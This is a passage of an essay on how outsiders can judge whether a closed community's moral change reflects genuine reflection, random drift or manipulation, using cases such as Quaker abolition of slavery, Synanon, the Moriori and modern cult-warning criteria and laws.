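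So two separate groups moved in the same direction, which chance is unlikely to explain, but they had heard the same witnesses. Most jurors saw no bias in the proceedings, though a few did, and one saw the uneven quality of the presentations as a deliberate attempt at manipulation. If that juror was right, adding a second jury would not have protected against the manipulation, because it would have watched the same presentations. Roberts (2020), in a study of three Scottish juries on wind farms, warns that such juries can be highly open to manipulation when organisers handle witnesses and evidence badly.

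The obvious improvement is to vary the witnesses too, with one team choosing them for half of the juries and a team with different sympathies choosing them for the other half. Agreement among all the juries would then count against both drift and bias in either team. Researchers don't seem to do this much. Barrett, Gal and colleagues report in *Beyond the Echo Chamber* that little work exists on how the selection of experts affects what a citizens' assembly decides. Health Innovation Manchester's *More transparency key to better public support for health data sharing* describes a more recent set of three juries on data sharing during the pandemic, all led by the same institutions. Between 87% and 100% of jurors were at least broadly supportive of each scheme.

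### A direction shared by many societies

History offers a larger but messier set of replications. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues that societies around the world have been moving towards broadly liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and by 2010 about half were. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has made slavery illegal, and most have abolished torture. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people are slowly discovering this.

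In his account, a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their neighbours and push their society a short way in the right direction. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists as well.

Huemer argues that the trend is not a random walk, because the changes concern many different issues but fit one coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. His argument is informal, but researchers in cultural evolution, who use methods from population genetics to study how ideas spread, have a more exact way to make it.

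### Testing a trend against drift

They start with a neutral model, in which people copy one another at random and no view has any advantage. Support for a view is then as likely to fall as to rise, on average, and it moves most when opinion is evenly divided. To put all the changes on one scale, the researcher divides each by a measure of how divided the group was:

scaled change = (new share − old share) ÷ √(old share × (1 − old share))

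Under drift, the scaled changes should average about zero. The researcher compares the actual average with its standard error, which is roughly how far from zero the average of so few changes would fall by chance.

Two invented communities record support for a view every ten years. In the first, support goes from 20% to 26, 31, 39, 45, 54 and 60%. In the second, it goes from 20% to 35, 28, 47, 38, 66 and 60%. Both series start and end at the same levels, and their average scaled changes are nearly equal, at 0.14 and 0.15. But the average is about twelve times its standard error in the first community and only 1.1 times in the second. Drift could easily produce the second series but would almost never produce the first.

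The test needs a series of reliable records, which few closed groups keep, and the result can depend on how the researcher divides those records into periods. With only six changes, the test can also miss a real trend, so a community that appears to be drifting may not be. The choice of issues can also create a false impression of a trend. If someone follows a hundred drifting opinions and reports only the nine that rose, something will seem to have pushed those nine upward. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, suspects that some of the liberal trend comes from this kind of selection, though he thinks too much of the trend is real to dismiss it.

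The conclusion also depends on which dates are compared. In *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, one speaker points out that Western countries spent about five hundred years acquiring colonies and then about fifty giving them up. An observer in 1750 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that colonialism was an objective moral truth.

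Even a perfect result would rule out drift but not capture, because it would show only that something pushed opinion in one direction. If Ruth added one persuasive book to the library every year, support for her view might well rise as steadily as in the first community.

A very steady trend is also slight evidence against reflection. *Overcoming Bias' Testing Moral Progress*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson, points out that ideally rational people cannot expect their own opinions to move in a particular direction. Anyone who is 50% confident today and expects to be 80% confident next year should be 80% confident already. Rational opinions should change unpredictably as evidence comes in, yet liberal values have risen so steadily that people could have predicted the next step.

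This objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone is 50% confident of a claim and then gets a piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Their confidence moves to either 80% or 20%. If the claim is true, it rises four times in five, for an average of 68%. An outsider watching many such people would therefore see average confidence rise, even though none of them could have predicted it. Hanson's point does count against the idea that whole societies learned like ideal reasoners over several centuries, because after enough reforms in one direction they should have anticipated the rest. But Huemer never said they were ideal reasoners. He argues that people can move only a short distance from what their neighbours believe, so he should expect steady change in one direction.

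### What else could push societies the same way?

Hanson's own explanation is wealth. According to Overcoming Bias, one of the two main dimensions on which national values differ is closely related to average income. Richer countries score higher on it, countries move up as they get richer, and sudden jumps in wealth go with sudden jumps in values. He adds that differences between countries at any one time are hard to explain by moral learning, since people who know what foreigners think should learn from them.

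Huemer had considered a similar explanation and replied that no plausible gene would make people liberal only when their society is rich. Hanson answers that people's values might vary with wealth whether or not anyone can trace the effect to genes. He seems right about that, but wealth could also change values through reflection, since it pays for schools, books and time to think. To rule out reflection, one would need to know how wealth changed people's minds.

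Contact between societies is a more basic difficulty, because it undermines the claim that they are separate cases. The sceptic in Slate Star Codex's dialogue observes that people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties on important occasions, and nobody thinks they each discovered the correct thing to wear. India's parliament and bill of rights likewise owe something to British rule. If most countries took their liberal values from a handful of others, by imitation or by force, then there are only a handful of independent cases. Hopster makes a related point that campaigns over one injustice influence campaigns over the next, so it is no great coincidence that they moved together.

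In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Nathan Cofnas (2019) offers an explanation that would work even if the societies had never met. Most people in any hierarchy dislike being bullied by those at the top, and they demand better treatment whenever they have enough power to get it. Anthropologists have found no nomadic foragers who let one man give orders to another. Farming made large armies possible, and hierarchical states then destroyed or absorbed the foragers. Ordinary people have slowly been regaining their position ever since. As life becomes safer, they also grow more sensitive to violence and sympathise more easily with others.

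Self-interest and empathy both put pressure on people's moral views, but Cofnas argues that neither detects moral truth. He points out that people have claimed rights selectively. The American colonists declared all men equal but kept their slaves, and the French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man and then banned women's political clubs. If they had discovered a truth about equality, it is strange that they didn't notice whom else it covered. Huemer could answer that, like Locke, they had taken a first step and stopped.

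The two accounts differ more clearly about those who can't demand anything. Self-interest gives a rich country little reason to treat foreigners as equals, and no mainstream politician proposes to share a nation's resources with the world according to need, which fits Cofnas's account well. Self-interest does not explain growing concern for animals well, since animals do not organise or vote, so he has to rely on empathy to explain it. He concludes that convergence alone supports neither side.

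Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of this history but draws a different conclusion from it. Some philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes think moral truths are truths about what serves people's long-term interests. On that theory, societies whose members arrive at liberal values by pursuing their interests have discovered moral truths, and their convergence is evidence for those values. Whether self-interest discredits a shared view therefore depends partly on what morality is.

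A visitor to the farms can make some progress without settling that question, by finding out what people gave up when they adopted the view. Slate Star Codex's sceptic predicts that people will start respecting animals as soon as someone invents a cheap substitute for meat. If all eight farms gave up inheritance in years when nobody had any savings to leave, their agreement may show only that the principle demanded little of them. The agreement would be more impressive if one of them was a prosperous farm with no common fund, where most members were parents who stood to lose by it.

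## What do known cases of moral change in close-knit communities show?

In 1776 the Quakers of Pennsylvania and New Jersey told members who owned slaves to free them or leave the fellowship. Some of the owners were among the richest people in the region, which makes them comparable to the parents on the prosperous farm who give up their children's inheritance. Nearly every reader now thinks the Quakers were right, so we can ask which signs of reflection an outsider could have seen at the time, and whether groups that went badly wrong showed the same signs.

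The Quakers were less closed than the islanders. They traded with their neighbours, controlled the government of Pennsylvania until 1756 and published many of their arguments. But they decided what members could print, and they could expel, or "disown", anyone who broke their rules. To see the case as the outsider did, a modern reader has to ignore how convincing the arguments against slavery now sound.

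### From the Germantown protest to the 1776 rule

Quakers had no clergy, and their local monthly meetings answered to quarterly meetings, which answered to the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting. In 1688 four Quakers from Germantown, near Philadelphia, sent a protest against slavery up through these meetings. As Mueller explains in *Protest, 1688*, they appealed to the Golden Rule and argued that people who think stealing is wrong should not buy what others have stolen. In the text that ExplorePAHistory reproduces, they also invited a reply, saying they could not defend slavery to its critics unless someone showed them that Christians may practise it.

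The monthly meeting passed the protest against slavery to the quarterly meeting, which called the matter too weighty to decide. The Yearly Meeting then declined to judge it because slavery concerned so many other places, and the document was forgotten until 1844. In 1696 a minister named Cadwalader Morgan raised the subject again, partly because he feared that a slave would bring him more trouble than profit. This time the Yearly Meeting advised members not to encourage the import of any more Africans, but did not forbid them to buy slaves.

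The Quakers treated their most insistent critic, Benjamin Lay, much more harshly, and disowned him. Lay had kept a shop in Barbados, where he saw an enslaved man kill himself rather than submit to another whipping. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The “Quaker Comet” Was the Greatest Abolitionist You’ve Never Heard Of*, most Philadelphia Quakers owned slaves when Lay arrived in 1732, including at least three of the four men who led the community. One winter Lay stood outside a meetinghouse with a bare leg in the snow. When Quakers worried about his health, he asked why they felt nothing for the half-clothed slaves in their own fields. In 1738 he published a book that called slave-keepers apostates. At the Yearly Meeting that September, he drove a sword through a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, spattering the slave owners.

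The Quakers' stated objections to Benjamin Lay did not include his opposition to slavery. Kaharas reports in *Benjamin Lay* that they objected to his publishing without permission and attacking other members in public, and that they claimed he had never truly been a Friend. An outsider in 1738 could not easily have told whether they were silencing an argument or removing a disruptive man. But the overseers who had to approve publications would almost certainly have refused his, and a neutral-sounding rule like this one can protect slavery if slave owners apply it.

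John Woolman, a Quaker from New Jersey, kept to the rules by submitting his writings for approval and avoiding public criticism of members. But he recalls in *Extract from the Journals of John Woolman* that he privately refused to write a will because it would have passed on slaves, though he thought his refusal gave offence. In 1754 he published an essay against slaveholding, and the Yearly Meeting issued a letter on the subject. Quakers & Slavery, a digital archive, treats the two publications as a turning point in the Quakers' public position.

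In 1757 Woolman travelled south to visit Quakers who lived on slave labour. His journal, reproduced by the online library CCEL, says he would not accept free lodging from them because a gift obliges the receiver and draws him towards the giver's side, so he left silver coins for the enslaved people of the house. It also records that a fellow Quaker told him Black people were descended from Cain and that God had marked them for slavery. Woolman replied that Cain's family had died in the flood. Another man then suggested that the flood had missed the land where Cain's family lived. Even someone who shared neither side's reading of the Bible could have noticed that slavery's defenders kept adding assumptions to save their conclusion, although the only account of the exchange is Woolman's.

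Woolman had less success with the Virginia Yearly Meeting. Pennsylvania Quakers asked their members whether any of them imported enslaved people or bought them after they were imported. The Virginians had narrowed the second part to buying them for trade, which left members free to buy for their own use. Woolman pointed out that the Virginians already refused to buy goods taken in war, and that many enslaved people were captives of war. Nobody answered him, and the meeting kept its wording.

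In 1758, the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting began to discipline members who traded in slaves. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958) describes this as a trying time, since war on the frontier had led the Quakers to give up control of the government two years before. Reformers wanted stricter discipline and simpler living to appease an angry God, and they counted slavery among the community's sins. Woolman continued to argue with people face to face. *John Woolman Again, taken from FUMe Newsletter* quotes his account of going alone in 1759 to the homes of active members who held slaves.

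In 1774 the Yearly Meeting forbade buying and selling slaves and told owners to free theirs as soon as they could. In a 1776 minute, which appears in American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery*, the Meeting admitted that many members still had not done so. It told local meetings to keep trying to persuade them and to break with those who refused once persuasion was hopeless.

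Compliance was uneven. Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project* describes documents that freed 339 people between 1765 and 1790. Some of the documents took effect only after further years of slavery or when the owner died. Many Quakers sold the people they held instead of freeing them, and some left the Society.

### Why Philadelphia and not Barbados?

Christopher Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that Quaker practice helped critics of slavery survive. Anyone could speak in a meeting, so it was harder for Quaker leaders than for a priest to dismiss an opinion as unorthodox. The economy also mattered, because Quakers in the northern colonies could give up slavery without overturning their whole society. Enslaved people there were usually 5 to 10% of the population and did much the same work as poorer white people. In Barbados,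 sugar planting depended on slavery, and the Quakers there quickly silenced the few who objected.

Quakers in Barbados and the north shared a religion, so if reasons alone had driven the change, Barbados should have produced a movement too. But the northern Quakers still lost by the change, so self-interest does not explain why they made it. Self-interest seems to have determined where people would consider the argument.

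Brown also thinks that opposing slavery helped Quakers define themselves when many feared they had become like everyone else. Some slaveholders may therefore have freed people to remain good Quakers, especially once refusing meant expulsion. That would be conformity, even though it spread a view that others had reached by reflection. English Quakers readily endorsed the new rule, but hardly any of them owned slaves, and the well-connected ones at first refused to lobby Parliament against the slave trade.

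### A community that got worse

Charles Dederich founded Synanon in California in 1958 as a community where heroin addicts helped one another stay off drugs. It banned violence, and Black and white members lived together when few Americans did. In its main ritual, "the Game", members sat in a circle and attacked one another's conduct. Rank officially did not count during the Game. People who had never been addicts joined because they thought Synanon was a model for a better society.

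In 1973 Dederich poured a drink over a woman's head during a Game, and the ban on violence weakened from then on. In 1977 Synanon pressed long-standing male members to have vasectomies and pregnant women to have abortions, but Dederich exempted himself. Later that year, after his wife died and he took a new partner, he persuaded married couples to separate and take new partners. He gave reasons for these changes, for example that Synanon could do more good by raising other people's neglected children. Members beat people they regarded as enemies. In October 1978 two men from the group put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had won a case against Synanon. The snake bit him, but he survived.

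An outsider who recorded the same features of both communities would have found this:

| Feature | Philadelphia Quakers, 1688–1776 | Synanon, 1973–1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to members | Valuable property, though some sold people instead of freeing them | Fertility, marriages and often savings |
| Cost to leaders | Several leading families owned slaves | Dederich avoided the vasectomy and already had a new partner |
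| Stated reasons | Protests, essays and minutes by many people | Mostly talks by Dederich |
| Dissent | Punished Lay, later tolerated Woolman, then expelled owners who refused | Fierce criticism in the Game, but strong pressure to obey or leave |
| Speed | 88 years from first protest to final rule | About five years |
| Contact with those affected | Daily contact, but no formal hearing | Those affected were members and could speak in the Game |

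Synanon does as well as the Quakers or better on several of these features. Its members gave up more, and they could shout at one another about anything, while the Quakers threw Lay into the street. The clearest difference is where the changes started. The Quaker reform came from people without power, took generations and went against the interests of the community's leaders. Synanon's changes came from one man, and some of them followed events in his own life.

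The speed of a moral change is an unreliable guide to whether it came from reflection, drift or capture. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) notes that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade considered it an unalterable fact. A small group in London began to campaign against it in the late 1780s, and within a few years petitions from all over the country were reaching Parliament. That change was faster than Synanon's, and few readers would now call it a mistake. Slowness is also unreliable as a sign of reflection, since an outsider should expect drift to be very slow.

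### The Moriori law against killing

Records show who argued for what in Philadelphia and at Synanon. The Moriori are a Polynesian people who settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, around 1500. They had little or no contact with anyone else until 1791. According to their tradition, a chief called Nunuku-whenua stopped a battle and forbade killing. Men could still fight with sticks, but only until someone drew blood.

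In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived by ship and began to take over the land. The Moriori, who numbered perhaps 1,700, held a council. Younger men wanted to fight, but the elders argued that the law applied to strangers too, and the council chose peace. The invaders killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. By the 1860s only about a hundred Moriori were left.

Nobody knows why they adopted the law. Their tradition attributes it to Nunuku's revulsion at bloodshed. Another common explanation is that feuds were too dangerous for a small population on cold islands where the usual Polynesian crops would not grow. It may also have been chance, since one chief's opinion can spread to everyone in a small, isolated group. The surviving accounts date from the nineteenth century, so historians cannot check whether people complained about killing before Nunuku spoke, or who disagreed with him.

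At the council of 1835, the elders refused to make an exception to the law for invaders who threatened to destroy their people, which suggests that they held it as a moral principle by then. If people had valued the law only as a way to keep a small population alive, they should have made that exception. But the council met three centuries after Nunuku, and a rule that began as a practical truce could have become a principle in that time. The elders' sacrifice was enormous, and people still disagree about whether they were right.

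### Anderson on power and Condorcet

In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013) asks how anyone can know that the spread of opposition to slavery was moral learning without assuming that present beliefs are correct. She looks for the answer in how people came to change their minds.

Elizabeth Anderson's main worry is unaccountable power. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she argues that people who can impose rules on others tend to make rules that favour themselves and to believe that everyone accepts them. Argument seldom corrects this, because the powerful can ignore it. The people who suffer under the rules have to contest them in ways that disrupt ordinary life, such as strikes, boycotts and escape. Anderson compares this to the blind trials that protect medical researchers from wishful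 thinking. Contesting the rules this way does not guarantee the right answer, but it makes the answer more trustworthy.

Her example of reasoning without this protection is Condorcet, who devised the jury theorem and published a book against slavery in 1781. According to Bergès's *Slavery, the French Revolution and Condorcet’s Childhood Argument*, he called slavery an absolute evil and held that owners deserved no compensation for its abolition. Yet he wanted to keep everyone enslaved for at least fifteen more years and to spread emancipation over fifty. He thought slavery had left its victims like children, unable to look after themselves, and he feared disorder if they were all freed at once.

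Condorcet demanded women's rights immediately but set a timetable for ending slavery, and Anderson takes the difference as a sign of bias. The contrast alone is not conclusive, because Condorcet could have answered that slavery damages people in a way that women's subordination does not. But his timetable also covered babies not yet born, and Bergès asks how slavery could already have damaged them. Condorcet might have considered the objections that other writers of the period raised to the argument. Instead, he told the enslaved in his preface that they would never read his book.

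An outsider would have admired much of Condorcet's reasoning. He published it, started from a clear principle and did not defend France's profits. But he was wrong about what enslaved people were capable of, and they knew far more about that than he did. Ten years later the French Assembly used a similar comparison with children to justify keeping slavery altogether.

Anderson also shows that people can give evidence without taking part in a debate. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to ask for enslavement. This was evidence against American slaveholders' claim that their slaves were better off than free workers in the North. Anderson also argues that freed people influenced what emancipation came to mean. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) concludes that their participation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States produced freer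 working conditions than many white abolitionists' principles would have.

### Tam on honour

In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam denies that British abolition fits Anderson's account. Most of the people who signed petitions and boycotted sugar between 1787 and 1807 were white Britons. The former slaves Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano campaigned and wrote influential books, but they were a small minority. Enslaved people in the colonies did not take part in the movement directly or as equals.

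Tam also thinks most Britons already knew slavery was wrong. A shared idea of national honour, which rested on trade, property and prosperity, kept them from acting on this. Abolitionists succeeded because they persuaded Britons that slavery disgraced Britain. They called it a national sin and used a court ruling by Lord Mansfield to argue that it was foreign to English law. Tam calls this "We"-reasoning, because members of a group give one another reasons that depend on what the group stands for.

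Some of the evidence Tam cites counts against her claim that the public already knew slavery was wrong. She quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that even the people who fought hardest for liberty in England had at one time seen nothing unjust in enslaving Africans. If Bisset was right, many Britons at that earlier time were mistaken about slavery as well as reluctant to act. Others may have thought that nothing could be done, as HistPhil suggests. Tam accepts that slave resistance and moral argument contributed to the change, and that a group whose members all share an error may need criticism from outside.

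In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the timing of British abolition to the American Revolution and its aftermath. He told 80,000 Hours that each side in the quarrel over American independence had used slavery to discredit the other, though neither then meant to abolish it. Opposing slavery became a way to show good character.

A sound moral view can spread because it flatters the people who adopt it. An outsider who finds that most members hold a view out of pride has learned little about whether those who first proposed it had good reasons. This matters in closed groups because outsiders are much more likely to meet ordinary members than the people who began the change.

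### Is sacrifice a mark of reflection?

When a group's moral views change against its own interest, the change is unlikely to be a rationalization, because people rarely talk themselves into giving up what they want to keep. It may still not come from reflection, since a gifted manipulator can produce the commitment that leads people to make sacrifices. Synanon's members gave up marriages and the chance of children, and the followers of Jim Jones gave up their homes and then their lives.

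Suppose 60% of reflective groups and 50% of captured ones make large sacrifices for their new view. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so an outsider who began with a 20% probability of reflection should raise it to 23%. A stricter test would require that the people who led the change made sacrifices for it themselves, and that nobody in the group gained money, power or partners from it. If 40% of reflective groups and 10% of captured ones pass this test, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises from 20% to 50%.

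Synanon fails the stricter version. So does the island farm, because the parents' savings go into Ruth's fund. The Quakers do better, because freeing slaves mainly benefited the slaves, most of whom were outside the Society, and Woolman lost business and strained friendships over his principles. Still, reformers can gain authority from being right in public, and an outsider may not notice that reward.

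The stricter test can also mislead, since Jones died at Jonestown with the people he had led there. A change that requires little sacrifice is not suspect for that reason alone, because English Quakers who gave up almost nothing were right about slavery. An outsider should also look at how members comply. A Philadelphia Quaker who sold his slaves in 1775 met the demand that he stop owning people and made a profit, while the people he sold remained enslaved.

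### Is a hearing for those who bear the costs a mark of reflection?

One test, drawn from Anderson's argument, is whether the people who suffer under a practice can contest it. The Philadelphia Quakers mostly failed this test. Their committees spent years visiting slaveholders, and the minutes of 1776 express compassion for enslaved people, but the members made the decision. They still reached the right conclusion about slavery, so a group's failure to hear the people affected is not strong evidence that it is wrong on the main question.

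It may be better evidence about the details. Quakers who promised freedom only after more years of service had settled for a solution much like Condorcet's, and those who sold people had ignored those people's interests. Enslaved people would have objected to both. Friends Journal also traces the later exclusion of Black people from the Society to this history. An outsider might reasonably have trusted the Quakers' view that slavery was wrong while doubting their view of what they owed the people they freed.

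A captured group can appear to give dissenters a hearing. At Synanon, a man who did not want a vasectomy could say so in the Game, but everyone else could then attack him for it. By Anderson's higher standard, as Tam reports it, the powerful must be unable to ignore or dismiss the claims of the powerless. A visitor can test for this by asking for examples of decisions that people without power have blocked or reversed. Woolman learned a good deal about the Virginians' meeting in 1757 when he failed to change one word of their question.

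The mark also depends on who counts as harmed. Abolition was costly for slave owners, and the Quakers heard them at length. A Virginia planter in 1776 might have said that the affected parties had received a fair hearing. It is right to reply that the enslaved were the ones who mattered, but that reply relies partly on a moral judgement about whose suffering counts, which brings back some of the content test.

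Some affected parties cannot speak. Lay refused to eat meat because he believed that animals were God's creatures, but no animal could have joined his protest. Babies and people not yet born cannot protest either. If only organised resistance could correct moral errors, nobody could correct an error about any of them. Behaviour can sometimes stand in for testimony, since animals try to escape pain much as slaves tried to escape plantations. People who do not yet exist have no behaviour to observe, so an outsider can ask only whether anyone in the group has the job of speaking for them and has ever won an argument.

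### Hindsight and famous cases

Hindsight makes the signs in these cases look clearer than they were. Lay now looks like a prophet, but according to Smithsonian magazine, historians were still dismissing him as deranged long after slavery had ended. The Germantown protest is famous because abolitionists rediscovered it in 1844. If the Quakers had gone on owning slaves, few people would have searched their archives for it. Friends General Conference, a modern Quaker body, reports two researchers' warning that even the usual story of widespread Quaker commitment to racial equality is a myth.

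Relying on famous cases can also distort the likelihood ratios. Suppose 30 of 100 reflective groups made large sacrifices and 70 did not. If historians write about half of the groups that made large sacrifices but only a tenth of the others, readers will hear of 15 groups that did and 7 that did not. They will think 68% of reflective groups make large sacrifices, when the true figure is 30%. The same thing can happen with captured groups, since minor cases, such as a commune adopting a strange diet, get little attention. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

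Historians also cannot rerun the case. 80,000 Hours notes that a lasting campaign to abolish slavery started only once, and treats this as a sign that it might never have happened.

Readers can use the minutes of September 1776 to test their own hindsight. The people who ruled on slavery at that meeting also ruled, with equal confidence, that members must not hold public office during the war, pay a fine instead of serving in the army, or let their children take part in the war. Many of their neighbours thought this cowardly or disloyal, and readers today still disagree about it. Both rulings were a heavy burden on members and grew out of long discussion in the same meetings. If that burden and discussion are evidence for the Quakers' view of slavery, they are about as strong as evidence for their view of war.

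## Can warning signs identify a captured group?

Governments and psychologists have tried to list the signs of a captured group, so that outsiders could recognise a group like Synanon without judging what it teaches. Most of the signs concern conduct, such as how a group recruits and what happens to people who leave. Many are worth asking about, but there is little evidence of how often uncaptured groups show them too.

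### Lists of signs

The best-known list of warning signs comes from *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), by the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. He had interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform", a Chinese Communist programme of confession, study and group pressure. From the interviews he drew eight themes, which he offered as criteria for judging any environment.

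| Lifton's criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members hear, read and say |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or providential |
| Demand for purity | The world divides into the pure and the impure |
| Cult of confession | Members must keep revealing their faults |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is both holy and scientifically certain, so nobody may question it |
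| Loading the language | Stock phrases bring discussion to an end |
| Doctrine over person | When experience conflicts with doctrine, the experience must be wrong |
| Dispensing of existence | Only those who accept the doctrine fully deserve to exist |

The island farm would show few of the signs on this list, even though Ruth has captured it. A visitor could see that the library is one-sided, which is a mild form of milieu control. Ruth's false reports that everyone already agreed are close to mystical manipulation, but nobody else knows they are false. The islanders don't confess their faults or think outsiders are impure. A strict monastery would look much worse, because monks confess, obey a superior and limit their contact with the world, though many of them knew all this before they joined.

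Lifton studied people who had been through thought reform, so his interviews show what such environments are like but not how common the same features are elsewhere. To calculate a likelihood ratio for a feature, we would need to know how often it occurs in both kinds of environment.

A preface to a later edition of *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* adds that members of a cult increasingly worship its leader in place of the group's principles. This sign is easier to check, because an outsider could compare the group's early and late publications to see whether members now cite a person instead of giving reasons. However, many respectable religions would have failed this test in their early years.

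French officials have a longer list. Miviludes, the government agency that monitors abuses by sects, traces ten criteria of danger to a 1995 parliamentary report in its guide for public employees. Deputies wrote the report after the deaths at Waco in Texas and in the Order of the Solar Temple, and the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground. *Prévention et lutte contre les dérives sectaires* (2024), a circular from the Ministère de la Justice to prosecutors and prefects, now lists seventeen criteria, including a break with family, deceptive recruitment, great difficulty in leaving, exorbitant demands for money, an authoritarian and secretive organisation, and a worrying change in eating habits.

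The circular says that the signs differ in weight and that several together may help to establish abuse, but it doesn't say how many are enough. The number matters because, with a long list, a sound group can show several signs by chance. If each of the seventeen signs independently appeared in 10% of sound groups, about 24% of sound groups would show at least three.

Some of the signs are also much weaker than others. UNADFI's *Comment reperer une emprise sectaire* (2016), a guide from a French association that helps victims of sects, divides the original ten signs into general warnings and criteria specific to sects. Financial demands, trouble with the courts, public disorder and antisocial talk are only warnings. Mental destabilisation, a break with the member's former surroundings and physical harm are specific criteria.

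UNADFI's distinction would have helped a fair-minded Russian official in 1895. The Doukhobors defied the state, got into serious legal trouble and gave up meat on the instructions of a revered leader, so they showed several of the seventeen signs. But most of these resulted from their pacifism in a country with conscription. The French list also includes "violation of the founding principles of the Republic", which an official cannot apply without judging what the group believes. A group that correctly identified a moral error in those principles would show this sign as a result.

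### Mind control and the law

In 2004 a Moscow court dissolved the city's community of Jehovah's Witnesses after finding, among other things, that it broke up families and used "mind control". The European Court of Human Rights held in *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow v. Russia* (2010) that this violated the members' religious freedom. It noted that "mind control" has no generally accepted scientific definition, and that the Russian courts had neither defined it nor named anyone whose freedom of conscience the community had violated by such techniques. It attributed the family conflicts to relatives who would not accept a believer's way of life.

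The demand for named victims is a good one, and outsiders can make it of anyone who alleges capture. The court's point about families also weakens a sign that appears on most lists, since a break with relatives does not show who caused it. But the court also relied on members' testimony that they had chosen their faith freely, and sincere members of a captured group would say the same. A court should not dissolve a community without strong proof, but an outsider deciding only whether to adopt a group's moral view can reasonably withhold trust on much weaker evidence.

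The French law of 10 May 2024 makes it a crime to put or keep someone in a state of "psychological or physical subjection". According to the Ministère de la Justice, the offence involves serious or repeated pressure, or techniques that can impair judgement, which seriously harm the person's health or lead to an act that seriously damages their interests. Exploiting someone's subjection carries up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. The maximum prison term is five years if the offender leads a group whose activities create or exploit subjection, and seven if members of such a group commit the offence as an organised gang.

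Ruth might well escape conviction. She lied repeatedly to people who were unsure, and a prosecutor could argue that signing away an inheritance is seriously harmful. But subjection means complete dependence on or submission to another person, and the islanders could leave at any time. The law is also concerned with harm to individuals, while an outsider wants to know where a moral view came from. Harm doesn't settle that question, because a group can be captured without anyone suffering much, and one that treats its members badly can still be right about slavery.

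A committee of the parliament of Victoria, Australia, spent more than a year investigating cults and organised fringe groups. Its final report, *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), advises the state to focus on behaviour rather than define "cult" in law. It recommends a new crime of group-based coercion, for control so pervasive that it suppresses a person's capacity to live, think or act independently. Apparent consent produced by coercion would be no defence. The committee warns that a badly designed law could catch people who take part willingly.

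The committee says three indicators "reliably distinguish" a safe group from a coercive one. In a safe group, people join voluntarily and understand what they are joining, they can express doubt without punishment or rejection, and they can leave without losing family, friends, money or safety. A visitor would probably judge that the island meets all three, since Ruth's lies are secret. The Philadelphia Quakers of 1776 would fail, because they expelled members who refused to free their slaves, and expelled members could lose their friends.

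These indicators may still be good, but the inquiry's evidence could not show that they are reliable. The committee received 291 submissions and 317 responses to an anonymous questionnaire about people's experiences of such groups. Of the questionnaire respondents, 94.9% reported psychological harm. This is strong evidence that some groups do serious damage, but it can't be used to estimate how often the indicators would be wrong about an ordinary convent or commune, because people who were content there had little reason to respond. The committee recommends that the government develop shared risk indicators, and it found that no agency in the state collects data on involvement in such groups.

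It also found that children in coercive groups may look healthy and well cared for, and that their failure to report harm is not evidence of safety. But silence is weak evidence of safety. Suppose 20% of children in coercive groups would tell an outsider about harm, compared with 2% of other children. A child's silence then multiplies the odds that the group is coercive by 80/98, or about 0.8. If officials treat both complaint and silence as grounds for suspicion, no group could clear itself.

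The Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026) reached parliament on 29 July 2026 with 98 findings and 39 recommendations, and the government has six months to reply. The committee wants the state's law reform commission to report on the proposed crime by July 2028 and a bill to follow by February 2029. Victoria has since changed government. In *What Happens to the Cult Inquiry Now?*, a survivor's assessment written after the November election, McIvor (2026) notes that three of the committee's members now sit on the government side but expects opponents to argue from religious freedom. Bitter Winter, a magazine sympathetic to new religions, objects that the programme would build anti-cult ideology into the state.

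### What the abuse scales measure

Psychologists have tried to replace checklists with questionnaires that give a score. William Chambers, Michael Langone and colleagues published the Group Psychological Abuse Scale in 1994, using answers from 308 former members of 101 groups. They grouped items that tended to go together, which gave 28 items in four subscales: compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Respondents rate how well each item, such as members having to consult leaders about most decisions, describes their group.

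If people who report exploitation also tend to report anxious dependency, the scale is measuring something consistent, but that may include how bitter they feel about the group as well as what the group did. Everyone in the sample had left their group, and leavers can be unrepresentative, as on the island. Many had also come to the researchers through organisations that help former cult members, which probably brought in people with worse experiences.

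How much comparison groups help depends on which groups the researchers choose. In a later study in Boston, Langone compared former members of a controversial church with former Catholics and with graduates who had belonged to a mainstream student fellowship. The controversial church scored as the most abusive. But the graduates left their fellowship because they finished university, while people usually leave a demanding church because they have turned against it. That difference may explain part of the gap in scores.

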